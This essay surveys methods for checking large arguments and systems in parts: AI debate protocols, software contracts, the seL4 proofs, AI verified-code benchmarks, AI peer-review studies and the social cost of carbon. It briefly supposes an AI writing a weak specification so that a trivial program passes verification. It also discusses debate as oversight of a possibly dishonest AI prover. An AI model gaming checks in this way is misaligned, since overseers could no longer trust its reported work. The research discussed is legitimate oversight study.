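Those three researchers also co-wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which describes a simpler method. The prover again splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates how easily mistakes in the subclaims could change the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to such mistakes, the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one matters, and the process repeats.

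In the example with 60 studies, the opponent would choose one of the 40 that the prover says support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 10 of those 40 don't support it, so even an opponent who doesn't know which ones they are has at least a 25 percent chance of picking one.

Repeating the debate makes catching a false conclusion much more likely. Suppose each claim has 99 subclaims, there are three levels and ρ is 4. The full argument would have 970,299 claims at the bottom, but a single debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false conclusion. After 300 debates, the chance of missing it is below 1 percent. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier method limited a dishonest prover only on average.

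Li and colleagues also show that no method can do much better if it can only ask people for verdicts and can't examine how they reach them. If an argument needed every one of its 29,500 separately judged steps, any method that was right at least 95 percent of the time would need at least 26,550 judgements, no matter how clever the debaters were.

Even these results depend on people judging the smallest claims correctly. If every judge has the same misconception, more debates won't reveal it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they have yet to solve.

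Practical tests have only just begun. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed during training. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not clearly improve either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were not logically connected.

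Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the method's incentives and how models learn, not just from the models' size. Their experiment can't establish this, because all their models were small and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They also acknowledge that they didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments. If a prover can't split a claim sensibly, we can learn little from the experiment about whether the method would catch a clever prover.

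Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports more encouraging results for debate in general, using stronger models on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge, when the judge was capable enough. In one successful pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, with luck, the questions we care about will fall into two groups. Some, such as mathematical proofs, depend precisely on individual steps, and debaters could prove those in Lean. Others, such as scientific claims based on many noisy experiments, would be stable enough for prover–estimator debate. Ought's arguments about films belong to neither group, because people had to judge every step and one bad step was enough to leave the claim unsupported.

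## Software split into separately checked parts

A computer program can meet all four conditions that make a formal proof safe to split, but only if someone states exactly what each part has to do. Programs are already divided into functions, which take inputs and return outputs. A contract states what a function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its output. Once someone proves that the code meets the contract, other people can use the function without reading the code, just as they can use a lemma without reading its proof.

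### Sorting and searching

Suppose a program has to find out whether a number x is in a list. It can sort the list, compare x with the middle number, discard the half that can't contain x, and repeat. Here are contracts for the two steps and for the whole program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets its contracts:

```dafny
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
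  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)

method Search(b: seq<int>, x: int) returns (found: bool)
  requires Sorted(b)
  ensures found <==> x in b

method Contains(a: seq<int>, x: int) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> x in a
{
  var b := Sort(a);
  assert x in multiset(b) <==> x in multiset(a);
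  found := Search(b, x);
}
```

`Sort` guarantees that its output is in order and has the same multiset of numbers as its input, meaning that each number occurs equally often in both. `Search` requires a sorted list and guarantees the right answer for it.

Two strangers can write the code for `Sort` and `Search`, and a third can have `Contains` checked before either has finished. `Sort` guarantees what `Search` requires, and since b contains the same numbers as a, the right answer for b is also right for a. The `assert` line is a hint that helps the verifier prove this. If someone later replaces the sorting method with a faster one, only `Sort` needs to be checked again.

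Now suppose the author of the contracts forgets the line about multisets. This version of `Sort` passes its check:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(b)
{
  b := [];
}
```

It discards its input and returns an empty list, which counts as sorted because no two of its numbers are out of order. The verifier then rejects `Contains`, because the contract of `Sort` doesn't connect b with a. But if `Contains` had no guarantee of its own, all three functions would pass, and the program would report that no list contains anything. As with a final theorem, the contract for the whole program is the one people most need to read.

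### Programs that rely on each other

`Sort` finishes before `Search` starts, so their contracts form a chain. But two programs that run at the same time may each depend on the other's behavior. In assume–guarantee reasoning, you prove that each program meets its guarantee as long as the programs around it meet its assumptions.

For example, Ann's program adds 2 to every number it receives and sends the result to Bob's program, which adds 4 and sends the result back. Either program may also start the exchange by sending 0. Each program sends only even numbers if the other does. Both do in fact send only even numbers, although this reasoning looks circular. The first odd number would have to come from a program that had received only even numbers until then, and such a program could only have sent an even number.

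The same reasoning fails if the guarantee is that a program will eventually send something. Suppose Ann's program will send a number once Bob's has, Bob's will send one once Ann's has, and neither may go first. Both programs then meet their contracts while waiting for each other forever.

*A Logical View of Composition* explains that circular reasoning of this kind is unsound in general but works, under some further conditions, for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a safety property fails, there is a first moment when it fails, so you can argue as with the first odd number. There is no such moment if the property is that a program eventually sends something, because a program that hasn't sent anything yet could still do so later.

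Even for safety properties, the wording of the contract matters. Suppose Ann's contract says only "if Bob's program never sends an odd number, neither does this one". Her program can then send 3 and still meet the contract if Bob's answers with 7, because the contract doesn't consider which odd number came first. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, close this loophole by requiring each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption it depends on.

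Lean avoids these difficulties by forbidding circular reasoning, but programs that exchange messages depend on each other. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* shows that no compositional rule for such cases can accept every correct conclusion and reject every incorrect one. Lamport had reservations about checking systems this way and titled one paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

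### Running a stranger's program

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed a way to accept programs from strangers, similar to how mathematicians accept formal proofs from strangers. The recipient first publishes a safety policy listing the permitted operations and the conditions for using them. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer checks the proof and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

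The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, so the supplier can't prove something easier instead. Finding the proof may take a lot of work, but the supplier does it once. The recipient has to trust only the policy and a small proof checker.

The usual alternative is a digital signature, which shows who supplied a program. Necula points out that people you trust can still make mistakes or act maliciously. If someone tampers with a proof-carrying program in transit, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy, so it is safe to run.

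But code can be safe without being correct. Necula's main example is a hand-optimized function that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory addresses and to return an integer. A function that always returned 0 would meet this policy too, just as the empty list met the weak contract for `Sort`.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already proposed the method for programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. This kernel is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can crash every program on the computer.

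### A verified operating-system kernel

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, an operating-system kernel, do what a formal specification describes. The proof is 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 23 lines for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries.

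Earlier use of the C code had revealed 16 defects, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the system or let an attacker in.

The proof still relies on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The main ones are:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, including the code that manages the hardware's caches.
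- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know that this is false.

According to the seL4 website, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but people have found small defects in every kind of code the proofs don't cover. This is the project's own account, though its code and proofs are public and seL4 runs in commercial cars.

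Klein and colleagues divided the proof by function, with conditions that hold before and after each one runs. But around 80 percent of the properties they proved concern invariants, facts that the whole kernel must preserve. For example, seL4 keeps lists of the programs waiting to run. Any function that writes to memory might damage a list by accident, so the proof has to cover more than the functions that edit these lists.

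A small change to the code can therefore require a lot of new proof. One new feature, which combined existing operations, took a day to write, and updating the proof took less than a week. Another affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke several invariants, and the new proofs took about a person-year.

Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. If a specification of size 100 takes 100², or 10,000, units of work, ten independent parts of size 10 would take 10 × 10², or 1,000. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic because the parts together would need a longer specification. Splitting also doesn't help much with seL4, whose functions depend heavily on each other and whose proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. He has more hope for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, because most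 of its components have fewer than 500 lines and seL4 keeps them separate.

Two programs may not work together even if each has been verified. Researchers verified part of a library that runs on the seL4 kernel by assuming that the kernel's operations meet certain contracts. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody had proved this assumption. seL4's original proof shows that the code matches the formal specification, but not that the specification matches what the English manual leads programmers to expect. Sison reports that proofs of some of the unproved contracts are almost complete.

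### Two safe programs that leak a secret

The contract for `Sort` puts no limit on how much time or memory it uses. Two programs that each need 6 gigabytes of memory will run separately on a computer with 10 gigabytes, but not together. You can often deal with this by giving each part a budget and adding up the budgets. For example, seL4 can limit a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20 percent of the processor's time. Heiser expects verification of the version with this feature to finish in 2027.

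Secrecy is harder to check part by part, because two programs that each reveal nothing about a secret can reveal it together. Suppose your PIN is 4821. One program chooses a random number from 0 to 9999, say 7350, adds it to the PIN and publishes the last four digits of the sum, 2171. This reveals nothing about the PIN, because all 10,000 results are equally likely whatever the PIN is. A second program publishes the random number, which also reveals nothing about the PIN on its own. But anyone who sees both numbers can subtract 7350 from 2171, add 10,000 to make the result positive, and get 4821.

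A stricter contract, non-interference, would prevent this. It requires that secret inputs not affect what outsiders can see. If the random number counts as secret, the second program breaks this rule by publishing it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that non-interference carries over from the parts to the whole if there is no feedback between the parts. With feedback it can fail, although they also found a way to combine parts that preserves it.

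A contract like this covers only the channels its author thought of. Sison describes how two programs that share no memory can communicate through a processor's caches, which hold recently used data for fast access. A program that knows a secret can send a 1 by reading a lot of its own memory, which pushes the other program's data out of the cache, or a 0 by doing nothing. The other program recovers the bit by timing its own reads. Neither program touches the other's memory, so both would pass a check of memory access.

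To close this channel, the operating system has to clear or divide the shared caches and make every switch between programs take a fixed time. Many common processors lack the necessary instructions. Sison's group has helped develop a processor that has them, and is working on a proof that seL4 can use them to prevent such leaks.

### AI systems that write verified code

The proof of seL4 took about nine times as much work as the code, so verification would take people much less work if AI systems could write the proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with Isabelle's search tools. It proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. But people had already stated those theorems, so the system did not have to decide how to divide up the proof.

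*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested AI systems on writing programs from formal specifications and proving that the programs met them. The success rate was 82.2 percent in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 26.8 percent in Lean. On one set of Lean tasks, it was 7.6 percent.

Dafny programs can use ordinary mathematical integers, whereas proofs in Verus have to account for numbers that grow too large for the memory that holds them. Models probably scored low in Lean because their training used it mostly for mathematics. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, are both from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

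Success in this test means that the program meets the specification it was given. In practice, somebody also has to turn a request in ordinary language into a specification. If an AI system writes both the specification and the program, it could leave out the line about multisets and then "sort" every list by returning an empty one.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tests specification writing and code writing together because errors in a generated specification can change what the code is supposed to do. It separately checks whether the specification covers everything in the original request and whether the code meets the specification. A model that does well on each task alone may do less well on the two combined. For example, it might specify 80 percent of problems correctly and write correct code for 80 percent, but succeed at both on only 60 percent.

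*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that the quality of AI-written specifications is largely unexamined. It adds that when verification fails, it is often unclear whether the specification is wrong or the model couldn't find a proof.

### When colleagues do the checking

Most software has no formal contracts. Before a team adds a change to its code, it normally runs tests and asks a colleague to review the change. A test checks only the inputs that its author chose. If the only test for a sorting function uses the list 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. The reviewer looks for what the tests miss, so the decision to accept a change depends on the reviewer's judgment.

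He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to this process at a software company that adopted AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests, or proposed changes, that they merged into the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 percent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

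| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output roughly doubled, but He and colleagues attributed an increase of about 46 percent to AI use after comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month. They also consider the company unusually favourable to AI because it set no limit on spending for the tools.

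The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, and at the rates in the table, the number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99. Reviewers did more work than before, but most of the extra work was approving pull requests without a comment.

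The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, which is some evidence that the company did not start merging much worse code. The merge rate is less informative because the reviews used to decide whether to merge had become less thorough.

The share of changes that are reverted is an imperfect measure of quality. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and a growing number of new changes makes this share look smaller. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they could not measure undetected defects or determine whether the code had become harder to maintain.

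## Scientific arguments split into claims and evidence

Scientific conferences are short of reviewers for much the same reason as the software company. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) lists 12,107 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 and 24,371 in 2026. Papers also seldom state what each claim relies on, so referees have to work it out from the text, and the next careful reader has to work it out again.

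Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes that authors write down a paper's claims and evidence once, in a graph modelled on leanblueprint. People would still read the paper for the story, but reviewers would use the graph, called a research blueprint here, to check whether the evidence supports the claims. The graph would not help them much in deciding whether a result is new or important.

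### What a research blueprint contains

A research blueprint has seven types of node, each with its own set of statuses:

| Node | What it records | Statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement the author defends | draft, stated, supported |
| Evidence | An observation, measurement or citation | missing, cited, verified |
| Assumption | A statement the author takes as given | given, questioned |
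| Definition | The meaning of a term | draft, stated |
| Question | Something unresolved | open, answered |
| Risk | An objection to a particular claim | noted, addressed, accepted |
| Synthesis | An argument that needs several premises together | draft, stated |

Each edge shows whether one node supports, expands, contradicts or addresses another. An author who doesn't want to be that specific can mark the two nodes as related.

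No kernel checks a research blueprint, so a claim's "supported" status is only the author's opinion. A reviewer who disagrees attaches a risk node to the claim. The author can then answer the objection in another node, change the supporting evidence, or move the claim back to "stated".

Ma has built a prototype that warns authors about roughly a dozen suspicious patterns. For example, it flags a claim marked as supported if nothing supports it, because such a claim is an assumption. It also flags circular support and supported claims that rely on something unsupported. Authors can ignore the warnings. The program can't judge content, so if an author linked last week's weather to a claim about a drug and marked the weather as verified, the program would accept the link.

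Synthesis nodes represent premises that support a claim only when combined. Two separate "supports" edges would misrepresent such premises, because they mean that each premise supports the claim without the other. Ma gives an example from the paper's own argument that peer review has become worse at filtering out bad work. Its three premises are that the effort of writing a paper used to deter unreliable authors, that AI has made writing take little effort, and that the effort of checking has not fallen to the same extent. The conclusion is about the ratio of writing effort to checking effort, so no single premise supports it.

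A synthesis node can also hide a long argument inside one block of prose. The prototype warns about a synthesis with only one supporter, but it can't detect whether the author could have split the argument further.

Ma's hypothesis is that blueprints help reviewers, and Ma suggests testing it by comparing how many errors reviewers find when they use a paper and when they use the matching blueprint. Even if blueprints do help, an author can split an argument badly and leave all the difficulty in one node. A dishonest author can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, although reviewers may find it easier to challenge a specific link than a paragraph. Ma also doubts that the format suits interpretive or ethnographic research.

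At least one research project already keeps something similar. The code repository for a cosmology paper, *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), includes a list of the paper's claims. Each entry points to the figures, stored numbers and code behind the claim, and to the other claims it depends on. If someone finds an error in one result, they can look up which claims it affects.

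### Earlier attempts to record arguments

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a model of everyday argument in 1958. In his best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant connecting them is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The model also includes backing for the warrant (here, the relevant laws), a qualifier such as "presumably", and a rebuttal such as "unless he has become an American citizen". Ma adapts the claim, data and warrant. In a research blueprint, the warrant can go on the edge between two nodes.

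Later projects tried to make parts of the scientific literature readable by computers. A nanopublication records a single scientific statement, such as "this drug blocks this enzyme", and its source. Micropublications, described in 2014 for biomedical research, also record the evidence and arguments for a claim and any comments on it. The publishing platform Octopus splits research into separate publications, so a researcher can publish a hypothesis without data to test it.

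None of these formats has replaced the ordinary paper. Ma says this is because authors had to do extra work to structure their arguments and got nothing in return while people were the only readers. This is plausible, but Ma offers no figures on how many researchers used the formats and no survey of those who didn't. The explanation fits the contrast with Lean, where mathematicians who write a good blueprint may get proofs from volunteers within days.

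Ma expects AI agents to take over much of the structuring. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) tested how well models could find the claims and evidence in AI papers. Most results were below 0.7 out of 1 on a score that combines precision (the share of the passages a model picked out that were right) and recall (the share of the right passages that it found). Newer models probably do better, but authors would still need to check the graph.

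### A drug trial in four parts

Suppose researchers give a heart drug to 5,000 patients and a placebo to 5,000 others. After two years, 400 patients in the drug group have died, compared with 500 in the placebo group. The researchers claim that the drug lowers mortality in people with this heart condition. You could split the argument like this:

| Part | What it has to establish | What a stranger can check from the record | What needs a laboratory, a visit or a new experiment |
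|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The counts of 400 and 500 deaths are right, and the drug group got the drug | Every patient has a recorded outcome, and the totals add up | Whether hospital or death records agree, and whether the capsules contained the drug |
| Randomization | Chance alone decided who got the drug | The groups were similar in age and health at the start | Whether doctors could steer healthier patients into the drug group |
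| Analysis | Luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference | The whole calculation, given the data and code | Nothing, if the data are right |
| Generalization | Patients outside the trial would benefit too | Which patients the trial excluded | Whether the drug helps those patients |

The analysis is the part most like a lemma in Lean. Anyone with the data can calculate that if the drug did nothing, a difference of at least 100 deaths in either direction would occur about once in 2,000 trials of this size. The researchers' skill and honesty make no difference to this calculation. If the researchers registered a plan before the trial, a stranger can also compare the analysis with it to see whether they changed the method after looking at the results.

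But the calculation only shows what follows if the counts are right and chance alone decided who got the drug. Suppose the researchers lost contact with 150 patients in the drug group and counted them all as alive. If 100 of them had died, both groups would have had 500 deaths. A stranger who received only the table of deaths could do the analysis perfectly without discovering the error.

A research blueprint would therefore put the parts into a synthesis node. The death count is evidence for the drug only if the count is correct and the groups were comparable. The graph can show reviewers that both need checking, but they would learn about the 150 missing patients only if somebody had recorded them.

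Generalization is different because checking the existing record more carefully cannot settle it. If the trial excluded everyone over 75, the claim about "people with this heart condition" goes beyond the evidence. A reviewer can point this out from the record, and the researchers can then narrow the claim or run another trial.

### When a prediction fails

Suppose a second trial finds no difference in deaths. The drug may not work, but the capsules may also have spoiled in storage, or the patients may not have taken them. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also relies on other assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all our beliefs about the world, and philosophers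 now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

This is a serious problem for checking science in parts. The counterexample to `mul_dvd_of_both` refuted only that lemma, so the planner could identify exactly what to repair. But after the failed trial, a reviewer doesn't know which node of the research blueprint to assign the risk to.

The usual reply is that scientists can test some of the assumptions separately. Suppose that before the trial you were 80 percent sure that the drug works and, independently, 90 percent sure that the capsules were good. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the trial fails exactly when the drug doesn't work or the capsules are bad. The chance of failure was then 28 percent, including an 8 percent chance that the drug works but the capsules were bad. After the failure, the chance that the drug works is therefore 8/28, or about 29 percent.

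Now a laboratory tests capsules from the same batch. If they are good, the drug doesn't work. If they have spoiled, you learn nothing about the drug from the trial, and you are back at 80 percent. The laboratory test has its own assumptions, such as that the instrument is accurate, but the laboratory can check the instrument on a sample of known strength, and neither check depends on whether the drug saves lives.

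Quine's point still stands to some extent, because you can always protect a hypothesis by giving up some other assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's reasoning was equally sensible both times, and only new observations could show whether he was right.

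### How well AI systems find errors

AI systems can already check some of what a scientific paper records. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers.

Other researchers planted errors in papers so that they knew what there was to find. Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*.

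A paper can also differ from the code that produced its results. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies of this kind, and *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used them to test a team of AI agents.

| Test | Best result for recall | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, acknowledged errors | o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI papers | GPT-5 checker | 60.0% of 90 planted errors | 83.2% of 316 flags |
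| Jayaram and colleagues, 29 errors in equations and proofs | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% | not reported |
| Litvak, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% of flags clearly false |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 13% of flags clearly false |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych, paper against code | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 88.0% for GPT-5, on 20 papers |
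| Liu and colleagues, same discrepancies | Dude with GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 93.7% |

The precision figures are hard to compare because the studies counted correct flags differently. Son and colleagues counted a flag as wrong if it did not match one of their 91 errors, because they thought the papers were very unlikely to contain others. Bianchi and colleagues checked the flags themselves and confirmed 263 of 316 in published papers, though most were minor. They had chosen papers in which the checker reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision could differ on other papers. Liu and colleagues did not count genuine discrepancies that were missing from the original list.

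A model that flags almost every article is not much use to an editor. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open-weight models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. A manual check of some of these cases showed that the models were sometimes wrong, and sometimes right about something as small as a missing decimal point.

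Splitting a paper into parts seems to help AI reviewers find errors. The Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments by topic and sends each to a separate reviewing agent, which also sees the whole paper. Another agent then combines the reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors in a single attempt, and the full tool found 26. In one case, Gemini accepted a false claim about Banach spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. However, the tool also used much more computing power, and Jayaram and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement came from the splitting.

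They also offered the tool to authors before the deadlines of two conferences, ICML and the theoretical computer science conference STOC. Among survey respondents, 11.6 percent at STOC and 35.4 percent at ICML said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. But only 55.8 percent at STOC and 64.8 percent at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The survey had 857 responses for more than 4,700 reviewed submissions, so authors who liked the tool may be overrepresented.

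Checking facts with tools outside the model can also help. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical to run calculations in Python, check formulas with computer algebra and read the cited papers. It found 46.7 percent of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7 percent. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. On machine-learning papers, reading the sources gave Skepthical no clear advantage, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well.

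Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. An author who receives one has to work through the mathematics again to find out whether it is right.

### Errors of omission

All of these systems have trouble detecting missing information. Their combined findings in Litvak's test covered 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the other seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. The systems could overlook the 150 missing patients in the drug trial in the same way.

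Baumgärtner and Gurevych found something similar when models compared papers with their code. The models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step that the paper described, and worst at noticing when the paper left out an important step that was in the code. Looking for the code that matches each statement in a paper is easier than deciding which of a program's many details the paper should have mentioned.

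Liu and colleagues therefore had some agents start from the paper and others from the code. With GPT-5.4, this alone raised recall from 58.7 to 75.0 percent but lowered precision from 91.5 to 74.2 percent, because the agents reported trivial details of the code. Precision recovered once the agents could question each other's interpretations and filter out unimportant details. The complete system improved recall most for steps missing from the paper, by an average of 28.5 percentage points across four models.

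Even a good checker leaves much doubt about a conclusion that depends on many papers. Suppose 1 paper in 10 has a serious error, and a checker finds 70 percent of these errors with no false alarms. Of 1,000 papers, 930 pass, and 30 of those (about 3 percent) have a serious error. If a conclusion needs 20 such papers to be right and their errors are independent, there is about a 48 percent chance that at least one has a serious error. Without the checker, the chance would be 88 percent.

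## Policy analyses and safety cases split into parts

A government deciding whether to limit carbon dioxide emissions needs results from climate science, medicine, agriculture and economics, and no single reviewer knows all these fields. The government also has to decide how much harm to future people should count, which no experiment can settle. The social cost of carbon, which is the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, combines these facts and value choices in one number.

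US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). To value a regulation, they multiply the estimate by the number of tonnes of emissions the regulation would prevent. Suppose a regulation costs $100 million, prevents a million tonnes and has no other benefits. It would be worth $51 million at $51 a tonne and $185 million at $185 a tonne, so its benefits would exceed its cost only at the higher estimate.

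### One estimate from four modules

The US government used to estimate the social cost of carbon with three computer models, each of which covered every step from population forecasts to dollars of damage. Officials averaged the three results, according to Feedstuffs' *Social cost of carbon process needs strengthening*. They then asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to update the method. Their report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), recommended splitting the calculation into four modules. A panel member told EPRI Journal, in *Panel Calls for More Rigorous, Transparent, Defensible Approach*, that experts from the relevant fields could then develop each module separately.

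Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, built a model called GIVE on this plan:

| Module | What it takes in | What it delivers | How GIVE does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic | Past data and expert forecasts | Population, income and emissions up to 2300 | Statistical models and expert surveys |
| Climate | Emissions | Temperature and sea level | One model for the climate and one for the sea |
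| Damage | Temperature, sea level, population and income | Damage in each year, in dollars | Studies of deaths, farming, energy use and coasts |
| Discounting | Damage in each year and growth in income | A single value in today's dollars | A discount rate that depends on growth |

They ran the model twice, once as normal and once with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide in 2020. The difference in damage, divided by the size of the pulse and converted into today's dollars, is the social cost of carbon. They repeated this 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs and took the average.

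The result was $185 a tonne, with a 5–95 percent range of $44 to $413. The US government's figure at the time was $51. To find out where the increase came from, Rennert and colleagues started with DICE, one of the three older models, and changed it in steps:

| Version | Estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | $44 | |
| New climate model, forecasts and discounting method, at a 3 percent rate | $59 | $15 |
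| New damage estimates as well | $80 | $21 |
| Discount rate lowered to 2 percent | $185 | $105 |

The discount rate determines how much less a future dollar of damage counts than one today. At a constant 3 percent a year, $100 of damage in a century counts as about $5 now, and at 2 percent it counts as about $14. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent accounts for 74 percent of the increase from $44 to $185.

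That share partly depends on the order of the steps. If two changes each double an estimate of $50, the one you make first adds $50 and the other adds $100. The first step in the table also combines changes to three modules, so it doesn't show what each contributed.

### How growth connects the modules

GIVE calculates the discount rate with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number ρ (unrelated to the measure of stability in debate) is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of a harm only because it happens later. The number η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. GIVE uses ρ = 0.2 percent and η = 1.24, so growth of 1.5 percent a year gives a discount rate of about 2.1 percent, and growth of 0.5 percent gives about 0.8 percent.

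The National Academies point out that income forecasts from the socioeconomic module go directly into both the damage and discounting modules. This matters for the largest category of damage, deaths from heat. GIVE values an American death in 2020 at about $10 million and raises this figure in proportion to income. Suppose incomes and consumption grow at the same steady rate everywhere, and consider one American death a century from now:

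| Growth per year | Value of the death at that time | Value in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | $45 million | $5.8 million |
| 0.5 percent | $17 million | $7.3 million |

Faster growth raises the dollar value of the future death in the damage module, but it also raises the discount rate, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the damage team assumes 1.5 percent growth and the discounting team assumes 0.5 percent, the death counts as about $20 million today, far more than if both teams used 1.5 percent or both used 0.5 percent. Each team could defend its own number, and a reviewer who saw only one module would find nothing wrong.

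GIVE avoids this mistake by using the same growth path throughout each of its 10,000 runs. Specialists can therefore check what a module does with any given path, much as a stranger can prove a lemma for every integer. But they can't validate the discounting module entirely on its own, because Rennert and colleagues chose ρ and η to match both observed interest rates and their own growth forecasts. With much slower forecast growth, the same ρ and η would no longer give a rate close to 2 percent.

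The government's older method used a constant discount rate, which made discounting easy to check separately. According to Rennert and colleagues, this amounts to setting η to zero, which ignores how rich future people will be.

### Facts and value choices

Scientists can measure how much the planet warms or how many people die in a heatwave, but not whether a death in 2126 matters less than one in 2026. Before any adjustment for income, a harm a century away has 82 percent of the weight of the same harm today if ρ is 0.2 percent, and 45 percent if ρ is 0.8 percent. Frank Ramsey, the mathematician whose 1928 paper introduced the rule, thought it was ethically indefensible to give later well-being any less weight.

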